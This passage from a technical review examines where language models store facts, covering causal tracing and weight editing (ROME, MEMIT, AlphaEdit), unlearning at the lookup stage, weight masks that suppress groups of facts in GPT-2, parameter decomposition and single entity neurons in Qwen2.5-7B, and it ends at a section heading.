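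Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

One weakness of this analysis is that most edits succeeded, which left little variation to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at layer 28. Scores on reworded prompts are not limited in this way, but their relation to tracing is still very weak. The choice of layer alone explained only 27.9% of their variation, and adding the tracing results raised that to 30.3%.

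Inserting a false answer may also be the wrong test, since tracing measures where the model holds the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four other aims, each closer in some respect to what tracing does. They used four editing methods: ROME, a multi-layer relative of it called MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table gives the largest contribution of tracing under any of the four methods:

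| Aim of the edit | Variation in rewrite score that tracing adds to the choice of layer |
|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | up to 0.2 points |
| Make the model give the answer it gave under noise | up to 1.5 points |
| Erase the true answer | up to 0.3 points |
| Strengthen the true answer | up to 1.1 points |
| Force the true answer when the subject is noisy | up to 3.2 points |

Erasing facts matters most for the claim about entity-specific weights. If only a few layers held a fact, editing those layers should be the easiest way to remove it. But tracing helped least with erasing facts and with ordinary insertion. It helped most with an editing task that has no practical use, which the researchers included because it copies the tracing set-up almost exactly.

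They also checked the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have been most useful, and it added 0.2 points. The conclusion held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for wider tracing windows and for a different localisation method that sets activations to zero. All of these tests used short English statements and models with up to 6 billion weights.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

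ROME's second step searches for any output of the chosen layer that makes the model predict "Rome", without locating where the model stores "Paris". The search runs through the rest of the network, so if other layers push towards "Paris", it continues until it finds a vector strong enough to outweigh them.

This is possible because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score of "Paris", and that nothing else affects the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". An edit at layer 6 that eventually adds 8 to the score of "Rome" will change the answer, even though the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis of this kind, in which an edit overrides information from elsewhere, and summarize it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find it puzzling that the location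 of the edit hardly matters, since swapping a transformer's layers around does great harm.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits the explanation. In unedited GPT-2 XL, a sign of Elon Musk's birthplace first appeared among the ten most likely next words at layer 39, and "South" (for South Africa) ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the content of an existing memory, the new answer should have emerged at about the same layer as the old one. This is only one case, but ROME seems to have added a second way to reach an answer, which works in earlier layers.

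A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a fact is stored. It shows that altering one matrix can change the model's answer, but edits in many other places may do the same. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where activations carry the information, which they treat as a separate question from where an edit works best.

### Choosing the layers that look the fact up

An edit that overrides a fact leaves the original in place, and a different kind of question may bring it out again. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the location of an edit matters for removing the old fact, provided that the researcher targets the right stage of recall. They distinguish two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add facts to the model's representation of the subject, for example that an athlete plays basketball. In the extraction stage, later components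 pick out the fact needed to answer the prompt and turn it into a word. Methods such as causal tracing measure only a component's effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that this favours the extraction stage, where an edit would hide the fact without removing it.

They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. For CounterFact, which has too many possible answers for probes, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer's score, and then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

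Next, they fine-tuned the models to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and let only the chosen components change. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights, so none had an advantage in size. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the whole model. Averaged over the three models, they found large differences:

- In multiple-choice questions, a format that the fine-tuning hadn't used, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree. They led the others by more than 40 percentage points in how often the model chose the new sport.
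- The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. After edits based on causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly lost facts, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.
- Probes could still read the original sport in the early layers almost perfectly after tracing-based edits. After lookup edits they found it far less often.

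The third result partly follows from the method, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The other two results don't have this problem and are good evidence that a model can give a new answer and still hold the old one.

When the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, however, most edit locations did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the small sets of athletes. On CounterFact the models relearned almost nothing under any method, and when a whole sport was edited, retraining on half the athletes revealed the answer for the rest. Lookup edits again did best in the multiple-choice test on CounterFact, and they did slightly less damage to neighbouring facts.

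Guo and colleagues present their work as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but the two sets of results are compatible. Guo and colleagues also found that editing at locations chosen by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the entire model. When they added a stricter test of success and another way of choosing the location, they found that the location does matter.

These results don't narrow an entity down to a few weights. The lookup edits could change every weight in whole MLP layers, and for the sports data these were the same layers for all athletes. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained masks that set individual weights to zero, and the lookup layers were still the better place to edit when the masks were equal in size. This supports editing at the lookup stage, but the comparison wasn't designed to show what the layers hold about one athlete and not another.

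### What happens as edits accumulate

ROME changes one fact at a time, and even a single edit can badly damage the model. Its formula divides by $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$, so the update becomes enormous when that number is tiny. Earlier studies had found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced the failure with an edit stating that China is in Antarctica. The update was about a thousand times larger than normal, and GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose fiftyfold. A later correction to ROME's code prevents this failure.

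MEMIT, from the same group as ROME, inserts many facts at once by solving for a batch of keys and values together and spreading the change over several layers. But over thousands of edits to the same matrices, small disturbances to other facts add up, and the model gradually loses abilities that no edit targeted.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to rule out such disturbances in advance. It starts with a sample of keys for knowledge that the model should keep, and computes a projection $P$ that turns every one of those keys into zero. It then allows only updates of the form $\Delta P$. For any protected key $k$,

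$$(W + \Delta P)\,k = Wk + \Delta(Pk) = Wk,$$

so the output for that key stays the same however large the update is. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the only protected key is (1, 0). The projection then deletes the first number of every key. A new fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) has to make do with (0, 0.8), which is enough to store it without touching the protected one.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and added smaller, newer models. They made 2,000 edits per model in batches of 100, then applied CounterFact's three tests:

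| Model | New answer ahead, edited prompts | New answer ahead, rewordings | Old answer ahead, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% → 99.3% | 10.6% → 93.4% | 89.5% → 69.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% → 99.5% | 24.5% → 94.6% | 78.1% → 66.1% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% → 99.8% | 18.1% → 96.1% | 83.4% → 75.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3% → 91.7% | 17.0% → 87.0% | 85.1% → 60.0% |

The first three rows closely match the scores AlphaEdit's developers published. The edits succeeded in nearly every case. Scores on the neighbours fell much more than after a single edit. They dropped by 12 points in GPT-2 XL, compared with 2.7 after one ROME edit, and by 25 points in the smallest model. Scores on zsRE, which tests unrelated facts, did not fall for the three original models.

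AlphaEdit's proof covers only the keys in the protected sample, so the losses don't contradict it. The Louvre's key may be outside that sample and overlap with keys that the edits use. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 numbers, so once 6,400 independent keys have fixed outputs, the matrix can't be changed any further without altering one of them. Each protected direction and each new fact therefore leaves less room for later edits.

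Suresh and Hariharan extended the series to 10,000 edits, while the original study had stopped at 3,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. They give the fixed size of the protected space as one reason to expect a limit, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. AlphaEdit kept more of its advantage on some of the newer models than on others, which they attribute to differences in architecture. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general tests of reading and common sense, and made the models worse at handling requests they should refuse.

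## Finding the individual weights behind a set of facts in GPT-2

ROME's edits leave open whether a fact depends on a few particular weights. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched for such weights in GPT-2. They trained a weight mask to find a small set of weights whose removal would make the model fail on a chosen group of facts and on nothing else. (Other researchers have used weight masks on the image generator Stable Diffusion, or imposed them during training.)

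The target facts are about ordinary words, not named people or places. Seven groups of 11 to 19 facts come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with statements such as "A chart is a map". Three groups of 36 to 40 facts come from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements such as "A fruit can be eaten". The researchers built each group by starting from one word and following its links to related words, so a group roughly covers one concept and those related to it. The model has to supply the last word of each statement.

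### Learning which weights to remove

The search covered the attention and MLP matrices in the upper half of the model. In GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, the upper half is layers 7 to 12. Bayazit and colleagues left out the lower layers because earlier studies had found that those layers handle basic features of language, which may be necessary for all facts.

With tens of millions of weights, nobody can try every combination. Gradient descent is much faster, but it needs to know how a small change in the mask would affect the result, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. The researchers therefore gave each weight $i$ an adjustable number $l_i$ and turned it into a score between 0 and 1:

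$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i + \varepsilon_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the score responds. If $m_i$ is 1, the weight is removed. The model always runs with $m_i$ equal to 0 or 1, but training computes gradients as if $m_i$ were the smooth score $s_i$, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator.

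Every weight starts with $\sigma(l_i) = 0.45$, so $l_i$ is about −0.2. Ignoring the noise, a weight stays in the model while $l_i$ is below zero and drops out once $l_i$ passes zero. Training raises $l_i$ if the gradient suggests that removing the weight would help. The noise moves borderline weights in and out, so the search tries many combinations. GPT-2's own weights never change.

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

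- **Suppression** pushes the damaged model's predictions for the target facts towards giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability.
- **Other facts** penalises any difference between the damaged and the original model's predictions on thousands of other facts from the same database.
- **Ordinary text** does the same for Wikipedia articles.
- **Size** is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$ over all the searched weights, so it favours a small mask.

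Bayazit and colleagues also left out one term of the objective at a time. Without the term that protects other facts, the mask removed only 0.2% of the searched weights, but that was enough to wreck the model's predictions for facts in general. The full objective produced a mask about seven times larger, apparently because sparing the other facts takes a more elaborate selection.

### The effect on target facts and on everything else

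For a single missing word, perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives the right answer, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to 1%. The table gives the average change in perplexity for the WordNet groups in GPT-2 small, with the original values in brackets:

| Part removed | Share of searched weights | Target facts (162.4) | Other facts (73.2) | Ordinary text (37.7) |
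|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned set of weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned set of neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The random sets contained the same share of each matrix's weights as the learned sets. Removing the learned weights damaged the target facts far more than removing random ones, and damaged everything else less. On ConceptNet, a mask of 0.9% raised perplexity on the target facts by 636.4, compared with 21.0 for random weights.

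Masks over whole neurons also suppressed the target facts, but they harmed other WordNet facts more than random removal did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that this happens because of superposition, where several facts share a neuron. A mask over single weights can remove part of a shared neuron and leave the rest.

The averages overstate the suppression for most groups of facts. Perplexity rose from 300 to about 2,500 for facts related to "magnitude", but only from 52 to 114 for those related to "building". In Bayazit and colleagues' figures for log probability, the right word typically kept about a third of its original probability. Before any removal, that word ranked only about 45th on average among the model's predictions, partly because a sentence like "A chart is a kind of" has many reasonable endings. The experiment therefore made unlikely answers even less likely, rather than making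 the model forget answers it reliably gave.

The test of specificity was also fairly easy to pass. It excluded any fact that shared a word with one of the target groups, so the results don't show whether removing the "fruit" weights damages other knowledge about fruit. When the researchers tried 20 new wordings on three groups, perplexity on the target facts rose by 492 to 916. But GPT-2 small was already very bad at the new wordings, with an average perplexity of 3,231 across target facts. If that average holds for these three groups, perplexity rose by about a fifth, whereas it more than tripled on the original wordings.

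The researchers repeated the search in larger versions of GPT-2, using the groups for "communication", "location" and "representation":

| GPT-2 version | Share of searched weights removed | Target facts | Target facts, random weights removed | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (117 million weights) | 1.2% | 168 → 547 | 168 → 193 | 73.2 → 73.9 |
| Medium (345 million) | 3.6% | 97 → 353 | 97 → 129 | 37.5 → 40.0 |
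| Large (774 million) | 1.8% | 101 → 5,881 | 101 → 108 | 31.3 → 34.5 |
| XL (1.5 billion) | 0.7% | 75 → 612 | 75 → 77 | 30.8 → 34.0 |

The learned masks beat the random ones at every size, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by at most 0.7 on average. But the results varied a lot between groups and runs. In GPT-2 medium, one of the two runs for "communication" failed to suppress the facts at all, and the masks for the other two groups covered about 5% of the searched weights. The huge increase in GPT-2 large came mostly from the "representation" group. The learned mask was also less specific in GPT-2 XL, where it raised perplexity on other facts by 3.2, or about 10%, compared with 0.1 for random removal.

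### Tens of thousands of weights per fact

The WordNet masks removed an average of 1.4% of the weights in the matrices searched in GPT-2 small. That is about 595,000 of 42.5 million weights, or 0.5% of the whole model. The WordNet groups averaged 14 facts each, so the masks removed about 42,000 weights per fact. This figure ranged from about 21,000 for the "communication" group to 67,000 for "representation", and was only about 10,000 for the larger ConceptNet groups.

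Forty-two thousand weights is about the number in 27 complete MLP neurons of this model. Dai and colleagues found four knowledge neurons per fact in BERT-base, which has MLP layers of the same dimensions. Those four neurons contain only about 6,300 weights, so the search over individual weights selected almost seven times as many weights per fact as the search over neurons. The comparison is rough because the two methods use different cutoffs and tests of success.

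The masks also contain far more weights than storing the facts would require. Specifying one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary takes less than 16 bits, which would fit into eight weights at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

The number of weights per fact also grows with the model. For the three groups in the table above, it rises from about 33,000 in GPT-2 small to between 330,000 and 400,000 in the larger versions, although the facts are the same. The size term may be part of the reason. It penalises the average over all searched weights, so each extra weight adds less to the penalty in a bigger model.

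The choice of layers also matters, so the size of the mask depends on the search as well as the facts. When Bayazit and colleagues searched only the top three layers of GPT-2 small, the mask removed about 170,000 weights and raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,185. When they searched all 12 layers, the mask removed about 3.7 million weights but raised perplexity by only 243.

### Different searches find different weights

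If a group of facts depended on a single set of weights, repeated searches should find the same set each time. The researchers ran the search three times for each of three groups, changing only the random seed. The three masks for the same group had about 3.7% of their combined weights in common. Masks for three different groups, found with the same seed, had about 3.6% in common. Masks for the same facts therefore overlapped about as much as masks for different facts, although using the same seed may have made the masks for different groups slightly more similar.

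Both overlaps are well above chance. Three random sets of this size, scattered evenly, would share about 0.005% of their combined weights. The masks also tended to be densest in the same places, especially the attention layers of the first and last searched blocks. But no neuron lost all its input or output weights, so the selected weights were spread over many neurons.

Removing only the weights that all three searches selected raised perplexity on the target facts by 7.9, compared with 379 for a complete mask, even though these shared weights would seem to be the best candidates for representing the facts. Removing every weight that any of the searches selected raised it by 1,984, so each mask alone had missed some weights that support the facts. The combined mask was much less specific, however, and raised perplexity on other facts by 45.

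Removing different sets of weights can break the same answer. Suppose that ten weights each add 1 to the score of "wine" after "Champagne is a type of", and that the next-best word scores 7.5. Removing any three of the ten lowers the score of "wine" to 7, and the model gives the wrong answer. There are 120 such sets of three, and some pairs of sets share no weights. A search will find one of these sets and identify 30% of the weights as critical, even though the fact depends equally on all ten.

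### What an optimised mask can prove

Choosing which weights to remove is itself a form of training. The search adjusts millions of numbers until the model without the removed weights meets the objective, so it may create a failure that reveals little about how the intact model stores the fact. A successful mask proves that removing a small set of weights can break recall, but the fact may also be stored in other weights.

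Bayazit and colleagues also trained a mask to keep a small set of weights that could produce the target facts with all the other searched weights switched off. The mask kept 0.2% of the weights. Removing these from the full model raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts, but also by 84 on other facts. They conclude that such a set may be able to compute the facts without being what the full model uses. A mask trained both to produce the facts when its weights were kept and to suppress the facts when those weights were removed needed 4.3% of the searched weights, about three times as many as the usual mask.

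If the suppression had depended on an exact combination of weights, removing a few more at random might have brought the facts back. The researchers tested this, and the facts stayed suppressed.

In another test, the researchers removed the weights for facts behind 363 multiple-choice questions and then trained the model to answer questions of this kind. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 22.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The intact model reached 37.2%, and a model with random weights removed reached 34.0%. Most of the loss disappeared when they also trained small additional matrices in every layer, with accuracy at 44.7% for the model with the weights removed and 48.7% for the intact model. The model may have relearned the facts or found another way to reach them, but this test can't show which.

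Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, adapted the method to single facts about named entities, such as the official language of a country. They used four models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and their masks selected MLP neurons and attention heads, not individual weights. For each fact, they trained a separate mask for each way of asking about it, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. Each mask had to make the model get the fact wrong in one format without affecting its answers in the others.

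In OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts lowered accuracy on questions about official languages by 29% to 89% in the target format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The researchers also replaced the country's name with a placeholder and restored only the activity of the selected parts, which recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. They had required the masks for different formats to share no parts, but the masks had almost no overlap even without this rule.

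Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode the same fact separately for different question formats. The masks alone are weak evidence for this, since the objective rewarded masks that affect only one format. But the researchers also followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. In 47.9% of testable cases, the model could give a fact in one format but not in another, even though it could already answer other questions in the second format. In a different experiment, removing the parts for one format left usable information behind, and the model recovered most of its accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

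### Splitting the weights before choosing a fact

A mask depends on the facts and question formats that the researcher selects. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing a network's weights into components first and then examining what each component does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

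$$W \approx u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top + \dots + u_Cv_C^\top .$$

Each piece responds to one direction, $v_c$, in the incoming vector and adds a multiple of $u_c$ to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate features that share neurons. But like a ROME edit, a piece may affect every weight in its matrix.

Any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the researchers add requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Removing any combination of the pieces not needed for that input must also leave the output unchanged.

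Removing pieces in different combinations helps the method detect pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, both seem irrelevant when they are removed together, but removing only one changes the score. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues' version, called VPD, searches for the most damaging combination instead, so it is less likely to miss a piece that the network uses.

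Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and found that many of the pieces it produced had recognisable roles. As a proof of concept, they used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested whether removing such pieces has a precise effect in larger models. They proposed a method called ASPD, which links each piece to a feature of the model's activations, and compared it with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. To measure the effects, they separately trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They picked a target feature, removed the 1 to 50 pieces that appeared to affect it most, and calculated

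$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\text{change in the target feature}}{\text{change in the target feature} + \text{total change in all other features}} .$$

If the target feature changes by 2 and all the others change by a total of 38, the score is 0.05. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, its ratio to the score for removing the same number of random pieces. For the PD Transcoder, Cao and colleagues recast an existing method for analysing activations as a parameter decomposition.

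| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.040 (3.1) | 0.013 (2.7) | 0.053 (6.7) |
| PD Transcoder | 0.049 (3.0) | 0.012 (4.3) | 0.050 (2.5) |
| VPD | 0.017 (0.9) | 0.004 (0.5) | 0.020 (0.9) |

ASPD and the PD Transcoder were clearly better than random removal, while VPD was no better or worse. When Cao and colleagues targeted sets of up to 50 features in Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's ratio rose to 11.1 and VPD's was 0.8. VPD did poorly, but they trained all the versions themselves and applied VPD to single matrices in models much larger than the one it was developed on.

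Even the best edits scored only 0.053, which means that about 95% of the measured change was in features the researchers had not targeted. This change was spread over tens of thousands of features, so each may have changed only slightly.

This test targeted features rather than facts or entities. In a separate analysis, Cao and colleagues split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. They found one in layer 7 that responds to NBC, ABC, Fox and related names, so it is not specific to a single news organisation. The piece takes 3,840 numbers to specify but can alter all 2.4 million weights of its matrix. They did not report how removing it affects the model.

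## Single neurons for named entities in Qwen2.5-7B

The searches in GPT-2 started from groups of facts, but Yona and colleagues started from the entity itself. They looked for a neuron that responds to a person, place or film whatever the prompt asks about it, then tested whether the model's answers depend on that neuron. They call such neurons entity cells, after the grandmother cells of neuroscience. Their strongest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 530,432 neurons in its MLP layers, so one neuron is 0.0002% of them.

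### How the search picks a neuron

The researchers chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. These were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, mostly titles of films and series. Each search prompt combined an entity with an attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" or "The role of Donald Trump". The researchers recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. The prompts for each entity cover different facts, whereas Dai and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons by rewording a single fact.

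Some neurons are highly active on almost any text, so the researchers first measured each neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 general prompts. They then expressed its activation $a$ on an entity prompt as

$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, they ranked the neurons by a stability score,

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

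where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about one entity. Suppose that neuron A has $z$ values of 8 and 10 on two prompts about Trump, and neuron B has values of 4 and 20. A has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. B has a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 18. The top-scoring neuron becomes the candidate for that entity.

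Yona and colleagues wrote templates for 100 attributes but used only two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. A neuron can then score very high just because its two values happen to be close. One with values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800, well above neuron A, although it responds far less strongly. Among half a million neurons, some will have two values this close by chance.

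In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The researchers stress that they searched all layers, so the search range did not force this result. But the score probably favours early layers. The two prompts differ only in the attribute, and early layers have mixed little of that word into the representation of the name. Their neurons should therefore give similar values on both prompts, which raises their scores. This bias can't fully explain the result, because the same score picked deeper neurons in several other models.

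The procedure always returns one top neuron, so the 0.0002% figure follows from the method. The important finding is how often that neuron had a large effect.

### Reversing the neuron's signal

To test whether the chosen neuron is necessary for recall, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored the model's recall using the log probabilities of correct answers. The intact model scores 1, and the lower reference point is the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's name in the prompt.

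The Obama neuron is number 10,941 in layer 2. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −3, the recall score for Obama fell to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump was 0.996. The model still continued the prompt fluently. Trump is a reasonably strict control because he was also a president. Michelle Obama would be a stricter one, but she is not among the 200 entities.

Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed such a test, meaning that reversing them substantially reduced recall of their own entity without destabilising the model. The pass rate was 68% for places and 54% for people. None of the 16 top neurons in layer 0 passed. Several of these were for names that end in a common word, such as *Back to the Future*, *Inside Out* and *Doctor Who*, so the search may have found neurons for that word rather than the entity.

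Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is a much stronger intervention than switching the neuron off. Suppose ten neurons each add 10 to a signal that identifies Obama, for a total of 100. Switching one off leaves 90, while multiplying its activation by −3 makes it subtract 30, which leaves 60. If the model can recall facts about him only when the signal is at least 70, it fails in the second case but not in the first, even though all ten neurons contribute equally. The 0.123 therefore shows that this neuron can block recall of Obama. Showing that recall depends on the neuron would require a similar fall at a factor of zero.

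### Activating the neuron without the name

The sufficiency test used the 131 entities that had passed, with two questions for each. Given the entity's name, the model answered 109 of the 262 questions correctly. A question counted as correctly answered if the right answer's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

For these 109 questions, the researchers replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the position of X, they set the model's internal vector to an average over entities and then activated the neuron for the missing entity:

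| What the researchers did at X | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

Adding more neurons hardly helped. Of the 79 entities with at least one question in this test, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with several.

The activations could be far above normal, however. If a neuron's average activation over entities is $m$ and its usual value for Obama is $v$, the researchers set it to

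$$m + \alpha(v-m),$$

where $\alpha$ could be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, or 200. With $m = 0.5$ and $v = 4.5$, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the usual 4.5, but an $\alpha$ of 200 gives 800.5. They picked the best of the nine strengths separately for each entity, and they acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic.

The description of the method doesn't make clear whether the control neurons were also tested at all nine strengths, as a fair comparison would require. Even so, extra chances are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If a control had an independent 1.8% chance of success at each strength, it would succeed at least once in about 15% of cases, still far below 63.3%. The neurons clearly carry a signal for their entities, but the experiment doesn't show how often a normal activation would be enough.

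Scoring only the first token also makes the test easier. An activation that makes words related to France more likely could put "Paris" in the top five even if the model hasn't processed the question's meaning. Yona and colleagues mention this word association as a possible influence.

### Does the neuron track an identity or a name?

If a neuron represents Barack Obama rather than a string of letters, it should respond to any spelling of his name. The researchers repeated the search with variants of three names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. Since the scripts share few or no tokens, the Paris neuron must respond to more than one token. But the test covered only three entities and varied each name in a different way.

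The full list of 200 includes cases that point the other way. Three pairs of entities have the same top neuron:

| Shared neuron | First entity | Second entity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, number 7,726 | Japan | Empire of Japan |
| Layer 2, number 10,473 | Madrid | Atlético de Madrid |
| Layer 2, number 17,460 | Troy | Helen of Troy |

Japan and the Empire of Japan are closely related, but a city and a football club are distinct entities, as are Helen of Troy and the city of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activations at that word. These neurons may therefore respond mainly to the word and what it usually refers to.

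The Madrid neuron passed the reversal test for both the city and the club, so passing doesn't show that a neuron is specific to one entity. The Troy neuron passed for the city but not for Helen.

Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word, but they have different top neurons, in layers 1 and 4. The model's neurons can therefore depend on earlier words in a name. Other pairs on the list, such as Muhammad and Muhammad Ali, are less informative because their last words differ. A better test would use many names with the same ending, such as members of one family, and check whether reversing one person's neuron affects the others.

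### Weaker effects in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same procedure on six other models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was the same as in the original for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the reversal test. This agreement shows that the neurons persist through further training, but it doesn't show that separately trained models develop them.

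Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, also had its top neurons in early layers, but their effects were weaker. Only 42 entities passed the reversal test and had a question the model could answer, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in Qwen3-8B, so the researchers presented one between London and Paris instead.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with the four models from other families. This version of the activation test allowed up to five neurons. To pass, an entity's neurons had to restore the right answer's probability to at least 30% of its level when the name was present, and clearly beat both controls.

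| Model | Passed the reversal test | Also passed the activation test | Share of the 200 entities that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, most entities did not pass both tests. OLMo-7B came second, but reversing one of its neurons also harmed recall of the control entity. In the four models from other families, variants of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time.

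The differences may come from training data, which Yona and colleagues suggest may affect how visible these neurons are. The stability score may also pick the wrong neuron in some models, since it measures how a neuron responds rather than its effect on the model's output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons both ways for records about computer networks. In four of five models, the neuron that best predicted the information was not the one with the largest effect when ablated. A third possibility is that these models spread an entity over more neurons.

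Popular entities were more likely to have a usable neuron. The early layers of Qwen2.5-7B (layers 0 to 5) have only 113,664 neurons, too few for every entity to have its own.

### Access to facts and storage of facts

Even if a single neuron controls whether Qwen2.5-7B can answer questions about Obama, the facts about him could be stored in two quite different ways.

In one explanation, the neuron's output weights contain the facts. Its output vector is a sum of directions for facts such as Hawaii, Michelle and the Democratic Party, and later layers only select the one that answers the question. In the other, the output vector is an arbitrary code that means "Obama" and contains none of these facts. Later layers respond to the code by adding his birthplace, wife and party from their own weights.

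Reversing the neuron would block all of the facts about Obama whether the neuron stores them or only gives access to them, and activating it at X would bring them back in either case. The two main experiments therefore don't show which it does. Capacity doesn't rule out storage, since one neuron has ample room for these facts.

The neuron's output might contain the facts about the entity, or only a code that later MLP layers use to retrieve them. To find out, a researcher could keep the neuron active and disable those layers at the position of the name. Attention could still retrieve the facts if they were in the output, but most would be lost if the output was only a code. The researcher could also switch the neuron off and prompt the model with a description such as "the 44th president of the United States". If the model then recalls the facts, they must be stored somewhere else.

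Yona and colleagues favour the view that the neurons give access to knowledge about an entity rather than store it. They write that the neurons "gate access to distributed factual circuits" and describe them as a vocabulary of entities. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more generally in *From Observation to Intervention*, a perspective article on memory in brains and language models. They argue that a component with a strong causal effect may be one important step in a distributed process, and that a neuron can help retrieve a memory without storing all of it.

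If the Obama neuron only gives access to facts about him stored elsewhere in the model, 0.0002% is the share of neurons that can turn recall of those facts on or off, and the share that stores them could be much larger. Deleting the neuron would then leave the facts in the model, which matters for unlearning.

### How athletes' sports are spread over early layers

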